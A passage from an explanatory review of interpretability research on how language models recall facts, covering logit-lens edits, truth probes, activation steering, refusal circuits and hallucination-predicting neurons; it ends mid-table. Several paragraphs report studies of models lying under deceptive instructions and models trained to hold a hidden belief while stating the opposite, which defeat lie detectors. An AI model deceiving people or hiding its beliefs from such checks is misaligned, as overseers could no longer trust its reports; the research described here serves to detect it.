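| 8 billion | 73.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| 14 billion | 85.4% | 14.3% | 37.1% |

Larger Qwen3 models generally recovered more often, though the model with 8 billion weights did slightly worse than the one with 4 billion.

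These results don't provide a way to correct a model in practice, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction of the edit. The same formula could raise the support for a wrong answer, such as "Melbourne". The edit also worked whether or not the right answer was readable beforehand, so its success is not evidence that the answer was already available inside the models.

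Readable failures were no easier to repair than others, although they should have been if the right answer was almost written. In the main models, the edit repaired 74% to 90% of readable failures, depending on the model and tool, compared with 83% to 92% of all failures. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The readable one recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three of them the difference could have been chance. This may be partly because readable answers already had more support, so the edit added less. In the Qwen3 models, where the researchers recorded support directly, readable answers had more of it, and more of them had a rival that would stay ahead.

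The researchers warn against assuming that a model believes an answer just because the answer can be read from its layers. A middle layer can contain evidence for "Canberra" that later layers transform, suppress or redirect, and a probe can find the name even if the model doesn't "hold" that Canberra is the capital. *PatchLens* makes a similar point about the logit lens and adds that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

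The code for the first version of the paper, from March 2026, normalised the final vector twice before calculating the logits, which affected the paper's conclusions. The top token by these logits matched the model's real top token for only 16% to 88% of the prompts checked, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% with the corrected code. The first version claimed that raising the right answer's support almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B, and divided the models into two types on that basis. The October 2026 revision withdraws the division and reports a recovery rate of 90.7% for that model. The prompts and the set of failures also changed, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

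### The advantage of common tokens

The baseline favoured the rival in 67% to 82% of failures in the main models, by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits. A token's baseline also rose with its frequency in ordinary text, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57. A common name therefore tends to start with an advantage, as "Sydney" does in the invented example.

Some of this pattern comes from how the cases were chosen. The rival token won in every failure, and a winning token tends to be ahead on both parts of the margin. The link with frequency is less affected by this problem, because the researchers measured it across tokens and found it again when they averaged over unrelated Wikipedia text.

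To test how much the advantage of common tokens matters, Ruscio and Thompson removed from the final vector the direction most associated with token frequency. The models then chose less common tokens, but the right answer came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change. In the Qwen3 models, removing the direction did no better than a random change. Taking away the advantage of common tokens therefore rarely produces the right answer, because the right answer still lacks support.

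### The same fact in a different format

That support can depend on trivial details of the prompt. Ruscio and Thompson reformatted questions, for example writing "Q:" instead of "Question:", and found 18 to 45 cases per main model in which one format produced the right answer and another failed. They then copied the residual stream at the last position, three-quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. This made the right token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question worked in at most 12%, so the copied activations must carry information about the fact itself.

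Patching only the late feed-forward outputs worked in 50% to 90% of cases, which fits the view that these layers store associations. But patching the middle layers often worked too, and late attention helped in some models. The experiment shows where support for an answer can enter the final stages, but not where the model stored the fact.

The researchers also tested whether readable evidence affects the output by removing the right token's direction at the layer where the logit lens read that token most strongly. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the main models, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The evidence in the middle layers was therefore helping the right answer, but not enough for it to win. Part of the drop occurs because evidence that stays in the residual stream adds directly to the final logits. The test does not show that later layers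 use the evidence in any more elaborate way. For the main models, the researchers matched some records by question text, which could have mixed up repeated questions, but the Qwen3 runs avoided this problem and gave a similar result.

### From the first token to the full answer

A correct first token often does not lead to a correct answer. When the researchers applied the edit during generation in the main models, the first token was right in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30% to 38%. Suppose the right answer is "San Antonio" and the edit makes the model write "San". The model can still write "Diego" next, because the edit affects only the first step. Some of the recovered tokens also began another possible answer, though the researchers did not establish how many errors this explains.

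This qualifies Gupta and colleagues' finding that the first token is the hardest part of an answer. They measured it mainly on questions that the model answered correctly, where it evidently had the information needed for the later tokens. In most of the failures that Ruscio and Thompson studied, supplying the first token was not enough to produce the right answer, which suggests that the models often lacked the rest of the answer as well.

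The experiments also cover only one set of questions and models with at most 14 billion weights. For larger models, the closest evidence comes from their answers rather than their activations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts it tested, yet fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when asked directly. Less popular facts were harder to recall, and some facts were harder to recall when the question was asked in one direction than in the other. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%.

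## Whether internal activity marks statements as true or false

Ruscio and Thompson searched a model's layers for one particular name, such as "Canberra". Researchers use truth probes to look for a more general pattern in the activations, one that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. Many have found such patterns. As with any probe, though, the pattern may track only something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement is, and the model may not use the pattern when it generates text.

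### How to build a truth probe

Researchers start with short statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run the model on each statement and record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the final full stop, because that position has access to the whole sentence. Then they train a linear classifier on these vectors. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use

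P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where h is the recorded vector, μ is the average over all training statements, and w is a learned vector called the truth direction. The last step is to test the probe on other topics, because a probe trained only on cities may have learned something about cities.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also uses a simpler method, in which w is the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), so w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A new statement with the vector (2.5, 4) gets a score of 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73% that it is true.

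A probe could find a pattern in any set of vectors. To check for this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Llama model with 8 billion random weights in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC on statements about animals, where 0.5 is guessing. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probe.

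### The problem of negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network as a truth probe. Burns and colleagues had introduced a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searches the model's internal activity for a direction along which the members of each pair lie far apart. Marks and Tegmark then used simple, unambiguous statements on several topics. In Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. The two topics share almost no words, so the probes must have learned something fairly abstract.

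The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that such probes fail in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe did not generalize to statements containing "not". A probe that has learned only to detect whether a city and a country belong together will label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They describe the vector of a statement as approximately

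h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while the polarity direction t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". A difference-of-averages probe trained on affirmative statements finds a multiple of t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P, so how well the probe works on them depends on

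(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and the probe gets negated statements systematically backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in the early layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had made their measurements, each explained about 33%. The general direction dominated in later layers, where the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

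Bao and colleagues give a different reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, blaming weak models instead of weak probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only had to beat chance. The two replies are compatible, since a larger model may separate truth from polarity more completely by the layer that researchers probe.

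### Instructions and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also varied the prompt and the difficulty of the statements, using four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. One prompt contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Another put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles in many layers, and probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was added.

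The question also helped in some cases. Without it, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. With this question or one like it, the average rose to 1.0, and a probe trained on two-step sums reached 0.96. Asking the model to evaluate a statement therefore seems to make it represent correctness more uniformly across topics. The representation may be less uniform during ordinary writing, when nobody has asked the model to judge anything.

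Difficulty was a greater obstacle. The researchers built statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was therefore present for the five-city lists, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

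The harder statements used facts about city locations that the model could also use in the easy ones, so missing facts are an unlikely cause. But the researchers did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. For the hardest sums, the model may not have worked out the result in one pass, which would leave nothing for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed. The results show that a truth direction is reliable mainly for facts the model can recall and is not a general test of correctness.

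### Truth or something that goes with it

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting how plausible the text is to the model. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text. In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigned "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned only plausibility would therefore do badly on negated statements.

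Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained to detect truth with one trained to detect how likely text was. They trained the likelihood probe on text that stated no facts and ended with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It worked on some sets of true and false statements but did worse than chance on others, especially where true statements were improbable. The truth probes did much better overall, so they must detect something besides plausibility.

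Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe may have learned which statements people commonly believe, or which are easy to verify, and this objection is harder to answer. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot rule this out, since they deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, for which truth and common belief coincide. Bao and colleagues likewise suspect that their probes detect a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief. Testing probes on popular misconceptions would separate the two, and Cheang and colleagues' probes did poorly on errors that followed a strong learned association.

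The property may also depend on the surrounding text. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on bare facts, could to some extent distinguish summaries that matched a news article from those that did not. Because a summary can match an article that is wrong, the probes may respond partly to whether a claim has support, either in the model's weights or in the prompt.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements and asked for the answer "True" or "False", with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. The deceptive instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. It had little effect on Mistral-7B, which still answered 92% correctly.

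The researchers then trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the instruction called for. The probes worked well under all three instructions, with accuracy highest around layer 14 of 32 in Llama. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains under a deceptive instruction and that later layers reverse the answer, though they acknowledge that probes cannot prove this. But a deceptive instruction calls for "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so reversing the sign of a linear probe for truth turns it into a probe for this answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the probe detects the truth of the statement or the word the model is about to write.

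*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used role-play as a more direct test. Three models answered as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and the researchers ran eight existing probes on the 8,916 answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given as the same character. Bürger co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come only from people who doubted truth probes from the start.

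Lying adds a difficulty, because a researcher has to know what the model would otherwise treat as true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) reports that detectors based on activations or token probabilities improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, across 31 models with up to a trillion weights. Their accuracy dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, a belief Cooney checked in the models' written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

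### One direction or several

Truth probes may also find different properties on different tasks. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe trained on one task to detect whether a model's own answers are correct works on similar tasks, such as another kind of factual recall, but not on very different ones. They concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, examined how internal vectors differ between right and wrong answers in five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They took 50 questions from a test, appended the right answer and several wrong ones to each, and averaged the differences between the vectors for right and wrong answers. The average gives a direction, and new answers can be ranked by how far their vectors point along it. This worked much better than choosing the answer with the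 highest probability per token on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Model | ARC, by probability | ARC, by direction | TruthfulQA, by probability | TruthfulQA, by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 80% | 40% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 59% | 29% | 80% |

The directions from the two tests had little in common. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at most about 0.3 in any model and no more than 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each direction came from only 50 questions, and sampling noise lowers the measured similarity, so the true value may be somewhat higher. But the transfer results also suggest that the two directions correspond to separate properties. In three smaller models, a direction learned from ARC raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5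 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 38 to 45 for one learned from TruthfulQA itself. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a natural continuation of a text, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

A direction can be consistent across questions and still measure something other than truth. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the vector for the question alone, instead of the average for wrong answers, the differences were more consistent from question to question. But in the three smaller models, using the resulting direction to choose answers worked less well than using token probability, because the direction mostly reflected the presence of an answer. The TruthfulQA direction could have a subtler version of this fault, since 50 examples may be enough to capture how right answers on that test tend to sound.

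### Judging a statement and producing one

Most truth probes are applied to statements already in the prompt. When a model is generating a statement, as after "The capital of Australia is", there is no complete claim to classify yet. If the decoding rule picks "Sydney", a probe can classify the sentence at its full stop, but the false name is already in the text, and a signal at that position could at most lead the model to add a correction. To prevent the error, a signal would have to form earlier and affect the scores of the candidate tokens.

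Poulis and colleagues draw this distinction too, and study only statements supplied in the prompt. Two of the other papers report tests of their methods on model-generated answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and their results differ.

Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% of the answers were right. They kept the 80% that their probe rated as probably true, and 64% of these were right, which implies that about 20% of the discarded answers were right. The probe is a useful filter, particularly as they had trained it on simple statements and not on trivia.

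Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers per question and picked the one furthest along their ARC direction. The picked answers were right 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Picking a right answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to a mismatch in format, because the generated answers were longer and looser than the short ones used to find the direction.

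The tasks also differ in a way that could matter more than format. Bao and colleagues' filter can succeed by rejecting all the answers to a difficult question, which only requires recognising that the subject is obscure. Choosing among several answers to one question requires a signal that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, and only such a signal would help a model write "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

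In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations partway through a long solution predict if the final answer will be right. At arbitrary tokens, their probes were right only about 55% of the time. At the ends of sentences, accuracy exceeded 69% for several attention heads, and it reached about 78% when the researchers sorted the sentences into groups and trained a separate probe for each. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the answer will be right before it appears. Part of this information may reflect how hard the problem is, which would not indicate what step to write next.

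### Altering the direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a truth direction by altering it. Their prompts contained two labelled examples, a new statement about Spanish vocabulary and the words "This statement is:". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, they added the truth direction to the vectors at the end of the statement, in an amount that would move an average false statement to where the probe placed an average true one. The effect is

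(D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_false and D_true are the average differences for unaltered false and true statements, and D_changed is the difference after the change. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as genuine true ones. If D_false is −0.6, D_true is 0.8 and D_changed is 0.5, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and calculated the effect in the same way. The results for difference-of-averages directions were as follows.

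| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no facts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

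Directions learned from statements about cities controlled the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words. This is strong evidence that the vectors at the end of a statement contain information the model uses when it is prompted to judge whether the statement is true.

A probe's accuracy did not predict how much its direction affected the model's verdicts. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction that logistic regression found from cities and their negations had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference of averages. The probe trained on text without any facts, shown in the last row of the table, classified truth poorly. Yet adding its direction changed many verdicts, and in the smaller model it had more effect than the direction from "larger than" and "smaller than". A direction can therefore change a verdict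 about truth without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction may have had an effect because true Spanish translations are also highly probable text.

The experiment concerns the label of a finished statement. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, altered activations while a model was writing answers. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA. The best head classified 83.3% of the answers correctly. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and added to the output of each, at every new token, the vector

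α s θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction, s is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The table shows the results on questions not used to find the directions. The last column multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by replying "I have no comment".

| Model and change | True | True × informative |
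|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, unaltered | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, random direction | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, truthful direction | 45.1% | 42.3% |
| Alpaca, unaltered | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, truthful direction | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna, unaltered | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, truthful direction | 88.6% | 74.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Shifting the activations in a random direction had almost no effect, so the gains depend on the direction chosen. In Vicuna, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of its gain in truthfulness came from saying less. When LLaMA-7B had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, the intervention raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 28.8%. On three other tests of knowledge, the same directions raised accuracy by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points. The directions therefore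 help somewhat on other tests, but most of the improvement was specific to TruthfulQA.

Li and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between what a model "knows" and what it "tells", partly because the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This comparison is uneven because a probe would be right half the time by guessing between true and false, an advantage the model doesn't have when it writes an answer.

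Successful steering also does not show that the direction affects what the model ordinarily writes, only that adding more of it can change the output. The best settings moved each chosen head 15 or 20 standard deviations along its direction (α = 15 or 20), far beyond its normal range. Later layers may respond to a shift this large even if the small differences in normal text do not affect them. The shift may also make answers more cautious, and cautious answers are right more often on questions designed to elicit misconceptions.

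A better test would keep the prompt unchanged, remove only the natural variation along the truth direction while the model writes, and measure whether the model states more falsehoods. If nothing changed, that would suggest the model had not been relying on the direction, although other components could have compensated. The main experiments of Marks and Tegmark and of Li and colleagues do not include this test. Armstrong and colleagues propose that models represent correctness but fail to use it in their output, but they ran no interventions, so this remains a hypothesis.

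### Why prediction might produce a truth signal

A truth direction could improve a model's predictions without preventing falsehoods. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text that tended to group true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it also learned to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, and this lowered its prediction loss. The researchers report a similar pattern in pretrained models.

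In such text, an error early in a passage is a clue that more will follow. A model that detects the error can predict the rest better by giving false continuations a higher probability. The same signal an observer could use to flag "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false could then make the next sentence more likely to be false as well.

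## Learned features that make a model answer or decline

A truth probe classifies a statement already in the text. When an assistant replies "I don't know", it hasn't written an answer to classify, so whatever leads to the refusal must form while the model processes the question. Researchers have found activations at this stage that differ between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Altering these activations can make an assistant decline a question about a famous person or invent facts about somebody who doesn't exist. This is the strongest evidence so far that something like a check affects what a model writes.

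### Features for known and unknown subjects

Much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from the many thousands it has learned. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a sentiment or a city.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of whether a subject was familiar to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded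 the rest.

They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is

s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known subjects that activate the feature and f_unknown is the share of unknown ones. A feature that is active on 80% of known subjects and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To find features that work for any kind of subject, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score among players, films, cities and songs. They found features for unknown subjects in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

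The features that best separated known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features for unknown subjects were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The researchers found similar features in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

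### Steering an assistant towards refusal or invention

These features came from the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues tested whether they also affect the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They added a feature's direction d to the residual stream x at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

x_new = x + α d

They chose α so that the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-weight model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it otherwise declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly on average.

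The researchers also changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. The altered model declined much less often. This is close to the test missing for truth directions, because it removes a signal instead of adding a very large one. It is still imprecise, because it deletes everything the model writes along that direction at every token, including anything unrelated to familiarity.

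The features also affect recall. In Gemma, as in the older models described above, some attention heads carry facts from the subject's name to the last position. Two of these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered that weight even for known names, so the signal that promotes refusal may also stop the model from retrieving the fact.

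Ferrando and colleagues conclude that training the chat model repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. This is plausible, since a signal for familiarity helps a base model predict text. It can predict specific facts after a famous name but only typical ones after an unknown name. Training the model to abstain would then only have to link the existing signal to the words of a refusal.

The chat model used the signal poorly when asked directly whether it knew a subject. When told to answer "Are you sure you know the movie…?" with yes or no, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown subjects. Adding the features shifted this answer in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown subjects.

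### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features replace the feed-forward neurons. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered the activity of others. Each graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers tested it by altering the corresponding activations in that model.

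In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. Without the usual conversation format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

According to the graph, features that respond to almost any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activity. Sports-related features raise the scores of sport names, but for Batkin the "can't answer" features have more influence, and the reply begins with an apology.

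When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model output "Basketball".

A simplified formula shows how the parts combine:

c = max(0, d + u − k)

Here c is the activity of the "can't answer" features, d is the default input from the conversation, u is the input from unfamiliar-name features, and k is the suppression from known-entity features. With invented values of d = 3, u = 2 and k = 0 for Batkin, c is 5 and the model declines. With the same d and invented values of u = 0 and k = 8 for Jordan, c is zero, so the "can't answer" features don't stop the model from answering.

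The results of the interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Contrary to this account, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain why attention heads attend where they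 do. The study therefore shows that such a circuit exists in one model on a few prompts, but it does not establish how many of the model's refusals depend on it.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The same circuit can allow a false answer. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it responded that it could not confidently name one.

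The "can't answer" features were active for Batson, and the known-answer features were not. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the simplified formula, a k of 3.5 would still cancel a default of 3. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

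Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name without having the answer. Their graphs trace the start of the reply, where the model could either apologise or answer. The model had not yet written the paper's title at that point, so the circuit could not have compared it with anything. In the formula, c depends on the conversation and the name, and no term depends on whether the answer that follows is true.

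A circuit like this would do little to stop a model from writing "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Australia is a familiar subject, so the known-entity features would suppress a refusal whether the next token was "Sydney" or "Canberra". For the same reason, the circuit would miss most associated hallucinations, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

Ferrando and colleagues' method of sorting subjects has the same limitation. They counted a film as "known" if the model got two facts about it right, even if the model had never encountered the director's name. They therefore also looked for features that predict errors on particular questions, using only questions that the chat model had attempted to answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they found a feature at the last token before the reply that predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary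 text, this feature was most active on statements about missing information, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

This feature is closer to an estimate of whether the model can answer the question. But the model answered all of these questions, even when the feature was highly active, so high activity did not reliably lead to a refusal.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

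As with truth directions, such strong steering does not show whether the model relies on a feature's normal values. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They first reproduced the original findings. On 800 subjects, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. On 400 questions about unknown subjects, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

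On another 400 questions, the researchers changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its values on ordinary prompts raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Setting it to the value that steering reaches, which was higher than on any ordinary prompt, raised the rate by 12 points.

They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. "Installing" gives a question about a known subject the value from an unknown one, and "removing" does the reverse. The results are shares of the natural gap, the difference in how often the model declines questions about unknown and known subjects:

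installed share = (refusals after installing − refusals before) / natural gap

removed share = (refusals before removing − refusals after) / natural gap

If the model declined 60% of questions about unknown subjects and 20% of those about known ones, and installing raised the 20% to 30%, the installed share would be the 10-point rise divided by the original 40-point gap, or 25%.

Che and Li repeated the test with a broader signal, the average activation vector for unknown subjects minus the average for known ones. They calculated it from other subjects, for both Gemma and a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

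| Signal | Natural gap | Installed share | Removed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 27.7 points | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 27.7 points | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference of averages | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, difference of averages | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the individual features was clearly different from zero. The features track familiarity, but at their natural values they account for little of the difference in refusals.

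The broader directions had much larger effects. In Llama, giving a known subject an unknown subject's value reproduced about 40 of the 44.8 points. This is better evidence that familiarity affects whether a model declines than strong steering provides, because the inserted values came from ordinary prompts. But a difference of averages may also include other ways that well-known subjects differ from obscure ones, and there may still be no ordinary prompt that produces the edited vector as a whole.

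Removing the value from Llama's vectors had almost no effect, perhaps because other tokens or layers carried the same information. Che and Li found a similar pattern for a direction that controls another type of refusal, declining to follow an instruction. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. This difference may explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large effect when they removed a direction from the whole model.

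Another test compared accuracy on questions that used either a common or a rare name for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and made the known-entity feature more active. Copying the full residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points, so the common name's advantage comes from elsewhere in the vector.

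*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting an invented name and declining to discuss it, in four models with 1 to 9 billion weights. From layer 5 onward, one direction in the activations perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but steering along it barely affected refusals and made fabrication worse. A different direction controlled refusals but detected invented names only weakly.

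### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual feed-forward neurons, at the tokens of the answer itself. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron u, they measured its share of the layer's output:

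contribution = |n_u w_u| / |Σ n_v w_v| (summed over all neurons v in the layer)

where n_u is the neuron's activation, w_u is its value vector and the bars mean length. They then trained a linear classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty on the size of its weights that reduced most of them to exactly zero. The neurons whose activity counted towards a prediction of hallucination, which the researchers call H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the total in every model. In Gemma-3-4B, the classifier used about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

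The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new trivia questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The last column gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
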